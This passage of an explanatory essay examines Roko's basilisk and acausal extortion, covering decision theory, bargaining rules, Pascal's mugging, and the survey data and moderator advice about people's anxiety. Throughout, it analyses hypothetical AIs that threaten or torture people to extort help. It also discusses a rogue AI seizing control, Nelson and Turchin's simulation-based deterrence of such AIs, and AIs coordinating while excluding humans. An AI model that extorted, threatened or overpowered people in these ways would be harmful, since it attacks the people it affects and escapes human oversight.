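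I find no answer to this in the theories themselves. FDT recommends refusing in mechanical blackmail because the blackmailer in that case adapts to her target, running the program only if she predicts payment. If she ran it whatever she predicted, refusing would lose $1,000,000 and paying would lose $1,000, so FDT would recommend paying. The argument for refusing therefore has to assume that threateners adapt to their targets, which agents in a commitment race try not to do.

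Soares thinks that very few threateners would be stubborn enough to influence an agent that refuses threats. They would have to be willing to carry out the threat while knowing for certain that it would achieve nothing. Someone who makes a threat because it might work would give it up on learning that it won't. Soares's guess is reasonable for most threateners, but it doesn't rule out an agent that deliberately makes itself stubborn.

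Roko's AI could not easily win such a race against people. According to Armstrong, the baron has to act after the countess, so that he can respond to her and she can't respond to him. He must also be able to commit himself, and she must find his commitment plausible. An AI built after the donors have decided meets the first requirement, and an updateless AI may meet the second. The third is harder to meet, because the donors have no way to check what a future AI has committed itself to, while the countess knows the baron and can perhaps read his source code.

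### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Yudkowsky's proposal for avoiding these races comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, points out that a responder who follows either CDT or EDT will accept $1, since by then the choice is between $1 and nothing. A proposer who knows this will offer $1 and keep $9.

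A responder who follows a logical theory can gain the advantage over a proposer who follows CDT or EDT. If she is known to reject anything below $9, the proposer will offer $9. So the ability that lets an agent resist extortion also lets it extort others. When both players follow logical theories, each wants to be the one who predictably insists on $9, so they are in a race again.

Suppose the responder thinks that an even split is fair. If she rejects every offer below $5, she will get nothing whenever the proposer has a slightly different idea of fairness, such as offering her $4.99. If she accepts every lower offer, proposers will make lower offers. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept them with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off than if he had been fair. When he demands $6 for himself, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. He then gets slightly less than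 $5 on average, compared with the $5 he would have got from an even split. More generally, she accepts a demand for D dollars with a probability just under 5/D.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accepts | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | 83% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

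The responder rejects a demand for $6 just often enough to make it unprofitable, whatever the proposer's reason for it. The proposer may have committed himself to $6 years ago, or he may believe it is fair. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a passage of Yudkowsky's fiction in which a teacher insists to children that the rule isn't about retaliation, because an unfair offer could be a mistake.

People already do something similar, but more harshly. In one set of experimental results Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and only 20% of $1 offers. Proposers who offered $1 made $1.80 on average, but could have made $4.80 by offering half. People are also far more likely to accept $2 if they know the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more, which suggests they respond to the proposer's choice as well as the amount.

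Samin extends the rule to threats. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, gives each of them 2 on average. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. If the other driver swerves with probability p, the committed driver gets 5p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is below 2 when p is less than about 97.1%. So the other driver can swerve 97% of the time, which is much better than never swerving, and committing to go straight still gains nothing over the fair arrangement.

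The same calculation supports a milder version of the advice that Schwarz found insane. In mechanical blackmail, threats stop being profitable once the chance of payment falls to 99.9%. If a blackmailer threatened him by mistake, a target who paid with exactly that probability would lose about $2,000 on average, whereas one who always refused would lose $1,000,000. But his choice has to be unpredictable, because a blackmailer who could foresee the coin toss or dice roll he used to decide would threaten him whenever the result meant he would pay.

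The rule lets the target give in much less often when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. If the threatener gains V when the target gives in and loses C when the target refuses, the target can give in with a probability of at most C/(V + C). For an AI that stands to gain 10^12 and loses 1 by punishing, this is about one in a trillion, which in practice means never. Samin also advises against giving in when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

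Another problem arises when the parties can keep bargaining. If a proposer who has been turned down can make a second, fair offer, he gains by starting with an unfair one. A demand for $9 succeeds about 56% of the time, and if he gets $5 the rest of the time, he averages about $7.20. The responder could refuse to consider any second offer, but she would then miss good deals when the proposer had an honest reason for changing his mind. Following the rule also means that some threats will be carried out. Losing a few dollars one time in six is tolerable, but a crash three times in a hundred is a serious harm if unfair demands are common.

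### What has been proved

If a blackmailer predicts well and threatens only people she expects to pay, people who refuse lose less on average. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an algorithm, proof-based UDT, that refuses in Retro Blackmail. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, here losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that one of its policies would lead to that outcome. Only refusing can be proved to lead to losing nothing, because the researcher's copy would also refuse, so the algorithm refuses.

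No real computer could run this algorithm in full, because it has to determine whether a proof exists before finding one. More importantly, the algorithm is vulnerable to a different kind of pressure. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that player's number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the AI is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to predict this. Because the AI can simulate him completely, it predicts the 9 and writes 1, so it gets $1 and he gets $9.

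Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims for FDT to "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend on what an agent does and not on which theory it uses to decide. They had not constructed a fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they had no formal definition of fairness and did not know whether FDT was optimal. Schwarz thinks he has a counterexample. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he has them and is miserable. Heighn replies that a follower of CDT whose father also followed CDT would not have been born. Schwarz and Heighn disagree about whether the two sons face the same problem, which a definition of fairness would have to settle.

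Schwarz also doubts that it makes sense to suppose that FDT gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. Mathematicians suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that it recommends paying a blackmailer would imply both that the agent gets blackmailed and that the agent gets rich.

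The rule for unfair demands is not derived from a decision theory either. Yudkowsky writes that nobody has formally solved the game between two agents who both follow logical theories, and he presents the rule as an informal suggestion. Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining method can both avoid all waste and give the parties no reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky's rule wastes some money to keep the incentives right, and Armstrong's result suggests that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

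There is no general proof that logical decision theories are immune to threats. They recommend refusing when threateners consider whether the target would refuse before deciding to make a threat, but the claim that sufficiently intelligent threateners always do this is a conjecture.

### Whether people have this protection

A threatener cares about what a person will do, and agreeing with a decision theory is weak evidence of that. If someone agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares but would still pay on opening a blackmail letter, the blackmailer has the same reason to target them as anyone else who would pay.

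*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that people can acquire the protection by making the "great commitment", a decision to act from now on as they would have committed themselves to act. The author compares it to deciding in the evening to get up early, which sometimes gets people out of bed when they no longer feel like it. The author sees the commitment as a change in a person's psychology, not a discovery about what is rational, so even someone who agrees with Schwarz could make it.

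To show how demanding the commitment could be, the author adapts a scenario by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to choose between two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if it predicted that she would take the right box, and it makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Under FDT, she should take the left box despite the bomb, because people who would do so almost always find that box empty. In the author's version, she weeps, reaches for the glitter and then keeps her commitment. The author calls it an empirical question whether a real person could do this, and many people fail to keep much easier commitments, such as getting up early.

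How firm a person has to be depends on the threat. The mechanical blackmailer needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment, so someone who would hold out even one time in 500 is a bad target. An AI that risked 1 to gain 10^12 would be deterred only by someone whose chance of giving in was below about one in a trillion. Nobody can honestly claim to be that reliable, whichever decision theory they endorse.

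A donor doesn't need to be that reliable, though. As long as he can't tell a real threat from a bluff, his willingness to give in gives the AI no reason to carry out the threat. For now, this inability protects people far better than their resolve to refuse does.

A person can also refuse threats without accepting FDT. Schwarz points out that a follower of CDT with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and so would seldom be blackmailed. Heighn objects that this changes what the person wants and leaves the original problem unsolved. That is true, but such a person would still refuse to pay. Most of the responders who turned down $1 in the experiments had presumably never heard of logical decision theories. An AI also can't gain anything by threatening a person who finds the basilisk ridiculous and gives it no further thought.

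## Rival threateners and very small probabilities

A donor who finds the objections to the basilisk convincing may still think there is a small chance that they are all wrong. If he thinks the torture would be a billion times as bad as losing his savings, even a one-in-100-million chance of it outweighs losing them by ten to one. The April 2026 post's author argued similarly in the earlier LessWrong thread that a 1% chance of torture by a superintelligence would be no reason for complacency.

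### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose little, so the bet is worth making however unlikely God is. Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, reaches a similar result without infinite stakes. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses because the man is probably lying. The mugger replies that even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is honest would justify the deal if he paid back 2,000 times the money. Pascal thinks so large a return is even less likely, but the mugger keeps raising the offer. At 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky's own mugger demands $5 and threatens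 otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill more people than anyone could count.

The mugger succeeds because he can raise the stakes by talking, and his victim doesn't lower the probability enough to offset this. The basilisk's punishment has grown in much the same way. Roko wrote of "a living hell", and later versions involve billions of subjective years of torture, though nobody had found new evidence in between. Someone who gives in to this reasoning can lose everything he owns, because each new mugger can name a bigger number.

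Several proposed remedies also help against the basilisk, though none is decisive. One is to limit how much any outcome can matter. If no fate counts as more than a million times as bad as the donor losing his savings, a one in a billion chance of torture matters at most a thousandth as much as losing them. But this doesn't help someone who thinks the chance is 1%. The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a very low probability to any claim that one person has unusual power over huge numbers of others. That counts against Roko's appeal to 10^50 future lives, but not against a threat to torture the donor himself, which doesn't involve power over anyone else. A third remedy is to treat claims as less likely the more extravagant they are. A billion years of torture would take more of the AI's resources than one year and would probably not frighten the donor much more, so it should be less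 likely, though perhaps not a billion times less likely.

The chance of punishment is the chance that a superintelligence will exist multiplied by the chance that it would then punish people for not having helped it. People who take the basilisk seriously say that the comparison with Pascal is unfair, because many people expect someone to build a superintelligence, perhaps soon, while hardly anybody expects to meet a mugger with magic powers. This difference is real, but it affects only the first chance. Even if a superintelligence were certain to exist, the second chance could still be one in a trillion, just as a person who is certain that some god exists still has to choose a religion.

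One respondent in the thread thought the comparison with the wager was exact as long as the AI remained imaginary, because people can imagine countless agents with different demands, and each deserves only a tiny share of anyone's attention. If someone is really going to build a dangerous AI, the respondent argued, what it will do to the world is a far more pressing worry than any acausal threat.

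### A second AI that punishes the helpers

The standard objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for worshipping the wrong one. A commenter under *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* applies this to the basilisk, arguing that we can easily imagine being resurrected and punished for failing to pursue any number of goals, and that we have no way to know which god to bet on. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2010 when he imagined a second AI opposed to Roko's.

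Suppose AI A would punish the donor for not helping it, and AI B would punish him for helping A. Let a be the chance that A exists and punishes him if he doesn't help, and b the chance that B exists and punishes him if he does. If helping costs him c and either punishment is as bad as losing H, then helping is better only if

(a − b) × H > c.

The table sets c at 1 and H at a billion.

| Chance that A punishes refusal | Chance that B punishes help | Expected loss if he helps A | Expected loss if he doesn't | Better choice |
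|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | Help |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 | Don't help |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,001 | 2,000,000 | Help |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 2,000,001 | 1,000,000 | Don't help |
| One is 1 in 500 and the other 1 in 1,000, with even odds on which | | 1,500,001 | 1,500,000 | Don't help |

In the last row the donor knows that the two chances differ but not which is larger, so this knowledge doesn't help him decide. Making the torture worse doesn't help either, because a larger H magnifies the difference between a and b, but he still doesn't know whether that difference is positive or negative.

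A defender can reply that the donor's estimates of a and b are unlikely to be exactly equal. With H at a billion, helping is worthwhile if his estimate of a exceeds his estimate of b by slightly more than one in a billion, and nearly everyone's estimates differ by more than that. But such a small difference could reverse whenever he read another blog post, so he might give away his savings one day and try to undo the gift the next. Someone who lets such small differences between guesses decide how he lives is as easy to exploit as Pascal was.

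### Whether the simplest demand is the likeliest

The thread's author thought that probability a was larger than probability b, partly because the ordinary basilisk is a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Far more people have heard of an AI that punishes those who didn't help it than of one that punishes those who did. Since a threat can only influence people who foresee it, B has less to gain than A. A respondent answered that a story's fame among largely clueless humans has almost no bearing on which AI they build. The author agreed, but said that it might affect how an AI chose to behave once it existed. This is the best argument that a is larger than b, but it assumes that A would gain something by following through on its threat. There is reason to doubt that, because people can't tell whether A is bluffing.

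The author also argued that it would be odd to build an AI with exactly the opposite goal to A's. If A wants to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water, hardly any other AI will want to fill it with the opposite, whatever that would be. But B doesn't need the opposite goal. Two AIs with unrelated goals still compete for the same universe, so anyone who makes A more likely makes B less likely. If A has a reason to punish people for not helping it, B has a similar reason to punish them for helping A.

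The author replied that AIs which don't share human values might act together. They would all gain from making humans afraid to withhold help, so people could treat them as a single AI with a single demand. The respondent saw no reason to expect such an alliance, because these AIs would probably differ from each other as much as they differed from AIs that cared about people. The respondent even guessed that roughly human values might be the most common kind, because failed attempts to give an AI human values would be scattered over a huge range of goals, while successes and near misses would be close together. Both this guess and the alliance are speculative.

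Even if the demand were clear, nobody knows which acts favour which AI. A donor who pays for safety research might delay the AI he fears, or he might make a laboratory confident enough to build it sooner. The sign of a − b can therefore differ between acts, and he would need to know it for the act he was considering.

Giving in may also make b larger. English kings once paid Viking raiders to leave, a tribute later known as Danegeld, and the raiders came back for more. A respondent thought that obeying the AIs most inclined to extort people would similarly encourage other AIs to make threats. Some AIs might even punish people for having given in.

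Another respondent considered the common fear that other people will build the basilisk, which would make it safer to have helped them. This is a good reason to help only if people first settle on building an AI that punishes those who didn't contribute, rather than some other kind. It is hard to see why they would agree on that design, since they would all be better off without it.

### Critch's acausal normalcy

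In his essay on acausal normalcy, Critch rejects the assumption, common to arguments about A and B, that a person deals with one future agent at a time. He assumes there may be a great many advanced civilisations that can't communicate but can reason about each other, and thinks they would do better to work out what all of them would broadly accept than to negotiate in pairs.

In the usual story of acausal trade, one civilisation cares about animals and another about beautiful paperclips, so the first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives. Critch thinks the first civilisation should ask what the whole "acausal economy" values and produce that, because many others might then reward it at the same time. He thinks that civilisation can also help decide what the others will tolerate, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. The result resembles a society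 with norms more than a market. Civilisations can work out these norms through written arguments, which Critch prefers to simulations.

Critch expects many of the norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before you cross it. "You should get my consent before entering my home" is a better candidate for a universal norm than any advice about fashion. Similarly, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. Critch thinks humans have long been looking for norms of this sort and calling the search moral philosophy.

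Torturing people because they didn't help you would be an extreme violation of such a norm. If other civilisations refuse to deal with agents that do this, a basilisk might lose more from this than it gained from a few frightened donors. Critch believes that no powerful information hazard about acausal trade survives clear reasoning, and says he means this to be comforting. He adds that people who concentrate on the worst possible trades are unlikely to find good ones.

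The argument is only as strong as an AI's reasons to care what distant civilisations think of it. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an agent certain it has no equals would probably have no interest in cooperating. Roko's AI is close to this, because it is a singleton with no rival on Earth. It might still want something from other civilisations, or suspect that some are more powerful than it is, but these are guesses about its goals and beliefs. The same commenter thought that acausal cooperation is unreliable with few participants, so the argument also needs a very large universe with many civilisations.

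Critch doesn't think the norms solve the problem of AI safety. He notes that humans treat each other badly all the time despite having some version of them, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not discover and obey them automatically.

### Whether the norms would cover humans

The April 2026 post questions whether a norm against extortion would cover humans, and compares us to the microbes that people kill with soap without a thought. There may be a threshold of intelligence above which agents can verify each other's reasoning and make binding agreements, and humans may be below it.

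Yudkowsky made a similar point about ordinary power when Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, asked on Twitter whether several AIs might keep each other in check. He answered that superintelligences able to coordinate through logic would form a natural coalition that left mammals out. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues that following a logical decision theory doesn't make an agent friendly. He thinks people misunderstand the theory when they suggest that a paperclip maximiser following it might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds.

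These are good reasons to doubt that the norms would protect people from an AI that wanted their planet, but much weaker reasons to fear the basilisk. People kill microbes that are in their way, but they don't threaten microbes or torture them for failing to help. An AI that considered humans too simple to bargain with would presumably also consider them too simple to threaten acausally. The objection supports the basilisk only if people are sophisticated enough to respond to the AI's hidden policy but not sophisticated enough for the norms to apply to them. This is possible, because being extorted requires less sophistication than being party to a treaty, but the range is narrower than the comparison with microbes suggests.

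Humans might also have some protection without being parties to the agreement, just as laws against cruelty protect dogs because people care about dogs. If some of the superintelligences cared about humans, they could insist on a rule against torturing humans. A respondent in the thread added that extortion wastes resources, so another arrangement will usually be better for everyone, and a society of good negotiators should find it.

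### Threatening the AI back

Some people have proposed influencing a hostile AI with a threat of their own. Rolf Nelson's idea of punishing simulated AIs that torture people comes from a more general plan he worked out on a blog in 2007, which aimed to persuade a rogue AI to let people live even after they had lost all power over it.

In his main example, Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would accidentally build an AI that cares only about its own reward, but nobody knows which of them is competent. Before tossing a coin for the job, they announce that if the competent builder wins, the friendly AI will simulate the hostile AI the other would have built. It will give the simulated AI the same information it would have had if the other builder had won, and cut off its reward unless it treats people decently. The hostile AI can't tell whether Bob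 won and it controls the real world, or Alice won and it is in her AI's simulation.

Nelson gave the hostile AI a reward of 1 for seizing everything and 0.999 for taking control but leaving people reasonable freedom. Let s be the probability it assigns to being in the simulation. If it seizes everything, it gets 1 in the real world and nothing in the simulation, so its expected reward is 1 − s. If it leaves people reasonable freedom, it gets 0.999 either way. It should therefore leave them that freedom whenever s is more than 0.1%. After a coin toss, s might be near a half.

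The plan works best on an AI that can be satisfied, such as one that wants to finish a particular calculation. An AI that wants real paperclips may not care what happens in a simulation. Donald Hobson made this objection to *Message to Any Future AI*, in which Turchin expands Nelson's plan. If the AI's actions matter to it only in the real world, it will act as though it is in the real world. Turchin answers that someone might be testing the AI before releasing a copy, so an AI that misbehaved in the simulation would never reach the real world. He also suggests that alien AIs might be watching it and would trust it less if it mistreated the weak.

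Another objection is that a hostile AI, before it looks at the outside world, could make itself unable to understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would then find that the threat had no effect. But the simulators could carry on regardless. An AI that had made itself unable to understand threats would then get an average of 1 − s, and would benefit from having done so only if s was below 0.1%. This is another commitment race, with humans and their friendly AI now on the side of the threateners.

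Nelson noticed that it was strange to expect an AI to accept reasoning that people reject. Elga had argued that Dr. Evil should surrender, but in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson guessed that Elga would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place. Nelson's later list of ways the plan could fail, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), includes an AI that treats deterrence as coercion and has a policy of ignoring it or retaliating. If refusing threats is good advice for people, a superintelligence will probably have thought of it too.

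Turchin's version is also open to the objections to Pascal's wager. He estimates a probability of at least 50% that the AI is in a simulation, 10% that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and 10% that the test is mainly about whether it harms its creators. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. He thinks being kind to humans would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so its expected gain would be at least 5,000 times what it used. But the AI could imagine other simulators who were testing it for ruthlessness, just as the donor could imagine AI B. Nelson allowed for this in the 2012 list, noting that other simulation arguments might completely overwhelm the one about deterrence.

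How serious the ethical problem is depends on the penalty. Nelson's friendly AI only withholds a reward or switches the copy off, whereas Turchin asks future benevolent AIs to run very large numbers of rogue AIs and to switch off or severely punish those that aren't kind to humans. If the rogue AIs can suffer, this would be cruelty on an enormous scale, inflicted on minds that the benevolent AIs had created for the purpose. A realistic test might also need simulated people for the rogue AIs to mistreat, and if those people were conscious, they would suffer whenever an AI failed the test.

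Nelson tried to avoid such problems by saying that people carrying out his promise need not do anything they considered blatantly unethical, such as breaking a rule against hurting simulated beings. The exemption makes the promise more decent but less frightening, because a hostile AI that expects its judges to have scruples can expect them not to punish it. In his 2012 list, Nelson recognises that such ethical rules might forbid the simulations altogether, and that people who were already safe might not bother to run them.

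A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the plan described a version closer to trade than deterrence. A hostile AI that wins in one branch of the quantum multiverse spares the people there, and in return a friendly AI that wins in another branch runs the calculation the hostile one wanted. This seems morally by far the best version, because nobody is punished. It works only if the hostile AI cares about results in a distant branch and believes that the friendly AI will deliver them.

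### A common front against threateners

Individuals can refuse threats, but a group could go further and act together against anyone who makes them. One respondent in the thread suspected that this idea was behind Yudkowsky's undisclosed reasons for dismissing the basilisk, since he has written about such acausal coalitions in *planecrash*, a work of online fiction. The coalitions oppose agents that deliberately reverse other agents' values, doing things because others hate them.

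Readers of the story have tried to define reversal precisely. Aliens who demolish an inhabited planet because it lies on the shortest route for a road do terrible harm, but they aren't reversing the inhabitants' values, because they would have built the road there whatever the inhabitants wanted. They would be reversing those values if they chose the route only because the inhabitants would hate it. The basilisk clearly fits this definition, because it chooses torture for the very reason that its victims want to avoid it. Such a coalition might therefore object to the basilisk even if its members cared nothing for humans, since an agent willing to do this to the weak might do it to them if it had the chance.

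The definition is harder to apply to the coalition itself. If its members punish threateners in ways that the threateners hate, they seem to meet the definition too. Rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game also hurts the proposer because he wants the money. One reader joked that people call their own threats deterrence and other people's threats blackmail. Yudkowsky's approach seems to rely on a shared idea of fairness, so that a penalty is acceptable if it only stops the threatener from profiting. But agents with very different goals may not agree on what is fair, and a coalition that misjudged this could start a war with an agent that thought it was defending itself.

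The front could limit itself to refusing demands, protecting victims and declining to trade with threateners. That would be less cruel than punishing them, but the threatener might still carry out the threat, and the victims might not be the people who decided to refuse. According to one reader, the civilisation in Yudkowsky's story would let aliens destroy the universe rather than pay them $5 not to. Aliens who can foresee this and want only the money never make the demand. But if they have misjudged the civilisation, or are too stubborn to care, everyone else in the universe dies too, though they may never have heard of the policy.

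## How people have responded to the idea

Roko's argument requires some people to give more because they expect an AI to punish them for giving less. Decision theory can't settle whether anyone actually behaves this way. The evidence consists of anecdotes, moderators' impressions, press reports and one online survey. Most of it concerns fear, which is useful to the AI only if it leads people to help.

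### How many people worry

Roko knew of one person with nightmares, and by December 2010 he wished he had never encountered the ideas himself. An editor started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk because worried LessWrong readers kept sending emails about it. They knew intellectually that the idea was silly, but they obsessed over it and couldn't discuss it on LessWrong because of the ban. The editor later said that no more such emails had come since the article went up. Gwern thought that only a few users took the basilisk very seriously, and he was amused that outsiders could describe its effects on people in such detail without knowing anyone affected.

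The only substantial figures come from a survey of LessWrong's users and people who had left for related blogs. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that 3,083 people responded between 24 March and 1 May 2016. About 1,500 of them knew what the basilisk was, and a similar number answered a question about the longest they had spent worrying about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
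|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| An hour or less | 711 | 46.8% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week to three months | 19 | 1.3% |
| Nine months or more | 6 | 0.4% |

Of the survey respondents who had worried, 88% did so for no more than an hour, but 25 worried for a week or more, four of them for years. The survey's analyst gave the first figure as 93.8% by mistakenly including the 714 people who had never worried.

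The answers also depended on the wording. Only 331 people said they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk, and more than half of those said it was only because they worried about everything. But 804 people said they had spent at least a few seconds worrying about it. Presumably many of the 804 didn't count a brief worry as anxiety. At the time of the survey, 29 people said they were worrying about the basilisk, and another 60 said they were worrying about it along with everything else.

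Seventy-five people, or 5.1% of those who answered, thought Roko's argument was correct. Another 23.1% accepted the argument but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. The 5.1% may be too high, because a few per cent of people will say yes to almost anything in a survey. The analyst regretted not including an absurd question to measure this. Eight of the 75 had already said they didn't know what the basilisk was. About half of the 75 did not think decision theory made such thought experiments dangerous, which is an odd answer from someone who believes an AI will torture them.

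Most of the 75 probably weren't joking. The survey listed an invented story to catch people who claimed to have read everything, and only one of the 75 claimed to have finished it. Few people seem to have hidden their beliefs by skipping the subject. Only eight declined to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but went on to answer the next part of the survey, although believers could also have lied or given up at that point.

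David Auerbach's article in Slate quoted a friend's suggestion that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic people were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the association was much stronger for people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

Most of these respondents had spent time around LessWrong, where they could easily have met the counterarguments, so the figures may not apply to people who come across the idea in a video or a news article. Some of those people later join LessWrong. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user arrives who is worried about the basilisk or something similar. That estimate leaves out everyone who worries without joining a forum to say so.

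### Why more argument often fails to reassure

Newcomers who fear acausal extortion usually post about it, and other users explain why it doesn't work on humans. The newcomer then asks about a special case the explanation didn't cover. In Raemon's experience, no amount of explanation is enough, because the person still wonders whether they have misunderstood it and are still vulnerable. Therapists who treat OCD describe a similar pattern, in which reassurance brings brief relief and then a stronger urge to ask again.

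This seems to conflict with the experience of RationalWiki's editor, who stopped hearing from worried readers once there was an article for them to read. But those readers had been unable to find a refutation on LessWrong, whereas Raemon's newcomers had been given several, so a first explanation may help a lot even if later ones do not.

Learning more made things worse for the user who wrote the April 2026 post. This user first dismissed the basilisk, with some unease, because punishing past decisions can't change them, but began to take it seriously after learning about functional decision theory. In the earlier thread, the user ideally wanted a proof that the threat was impossible but would have settled for a very powerful counterargument. After a few months of asking, the user didn't think anyone had supplied one. Proof is an unreasonable standard for a claim about how unknown minds will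 behave, but anything less leaves some probability that a frightened person can multiply by an enormous amount of torture.

Vividness can also make an unlikely danger feel more likely. In a LessWrong discussion of the Slate article, one user recalled reading the description of Hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The user had always thought it absurdly improbable that Hell exists, but the passage made it feel more probable, even though a novel is no evidence either way. Someone who feels this way already agrees that the danger is remote, so another argument for that may not change how they feel.

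### What the moderators advise

Raemon suggests that people who have been very distressed for more than a week ask themselves why they are still thinking about the basilisk. They may find it important or interesting. But they may also be caught in a spiral that no longer has much to do with finding the truth, or be anxious for an unrelated reason and have attached the feeling to the basilisk. Raemon thinks one of the last two explanations is more likely for someone in distress, but admits that it is hard for that person to tell.

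Most of the practical advice would suit any persistent worry:

- Sleep, eat properly, see friends and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle.
- Find something else interesting to think about, so that the worry can wind down by itself.
- Ask a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations of limited length, preferably in person, with the aim of being able to move on.
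- See a therapist, or try a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy.
- If the thoughts are intrusive and persistent, ask a psychiatrist about anxiety and depression.

Raemon guesses that anxiety or depression needing medical attention is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. A commenter added that a therapist can help with anxiety about acausal trade without understanding the theory. This is useful because explaining it could easily turn into another round of arguing about it.

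Raemon also gives a short argument for no longer thinking about acausal threats. If they are dangerous, thinking about them probably makes things worse, and if they aren't, worrying is a waste of time. This leaves out a possibility that Raemon lists elsewhere in the post, that the threats are real and a person could do something practical about them. Someone who is already anxious will probably notice the omission. The argument works better as a reason to take a break from the subject than as proof that doing so is safe.

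Another commenter objected that advice about feelings doesn't answer the question, and that people who think the question is still open will resent being told to move on. Raemon found this hard to deal with, partly because Raemon considers it at least moderately likely that AI will kill everyone this century and thinks people should face that possibility. A newcomer may find both arguments equally bewildering. The commenter suggested that it is sensible to leave alone the many important questions on which nobody can currently make progress, which would let a person stop thinking about this one without first becoming certain of the answer.

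Raemon recommended Critch's essay on acausal norms to people who couldn't stop thinking about the subject, as a calmer way to approach it. A reader who had worried for about ten months replied that the essay made things a bit scarier, because it described a society of acausal agents, while the reader had been imagining them one at a time. The reader mainly feared having already thought about such agents in too much detail, and more reading could only add to that.

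Raemon doesn't claim to know how to relieve the worry, having never seen anyone go from really worried to not worried. But Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't frightened by it. Some work on making AI safe, while others have ordinary jobs and go hiking or make music.

### The basilisk as implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler examined the basilisk in a 2018 article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, as a case of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form but belong to no recognised religion. The basilisk resembles Pascal's wager, and the versions with reconstruction also include a judge with nearly unlimited power, a life after death and a punishment for people who heard the message and did nothing. The exemption for people who have never heard of the AI resembles the belief of some Christians that God will not condemn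 those who never had the chance to hear the gospel. A missionary who believes this has to wonder whether preaching puts people in danger, much as Yudkowsky wondered whether Roko's post did.

Singler's reading helps to explain why the idea can preoccupy people who consider themselves secular, and why it sometimes still does after the argument fails. It doesn't show that the argument is wrong, because a claim can resemble a religious doctrine and still be true. Religions also usually ask their followers for time, money and obedience, and many followers give them. If the basilisk had followers like these, there should be some evidence of what they have given.

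In popular culture, obeying the basilisk is mostly a joke. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video. Elon Musk made the same pun in 2018 and contacted her about it, which led to their relationship. According to the press release for her later song "We Appreciate Power", simply hearing the song would show future AI overlords that the listener supported them and make them less likely to delete the listener's offspring.

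### The reporting on Ziz LaSota

In 2025, the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota wrote on her blog that she had come to expect every unfriendly AI to join a coalition that would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in May that authorities had linked the group's members to six killings. One member, Michelle Zajko, denied any wrongdoing in a 20-page open letter from jail and portrayed herself and her friends as victims of a conspiracy. The newspaper described the members as united by a belief that AI could destroy humanity if left unregulated, which is also held by many people with no interest in the basilisk. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close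 to LessWrong, also spoke of a broader attitude when she told the Times that expecting AI to bring either utopia or everyone's death was already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

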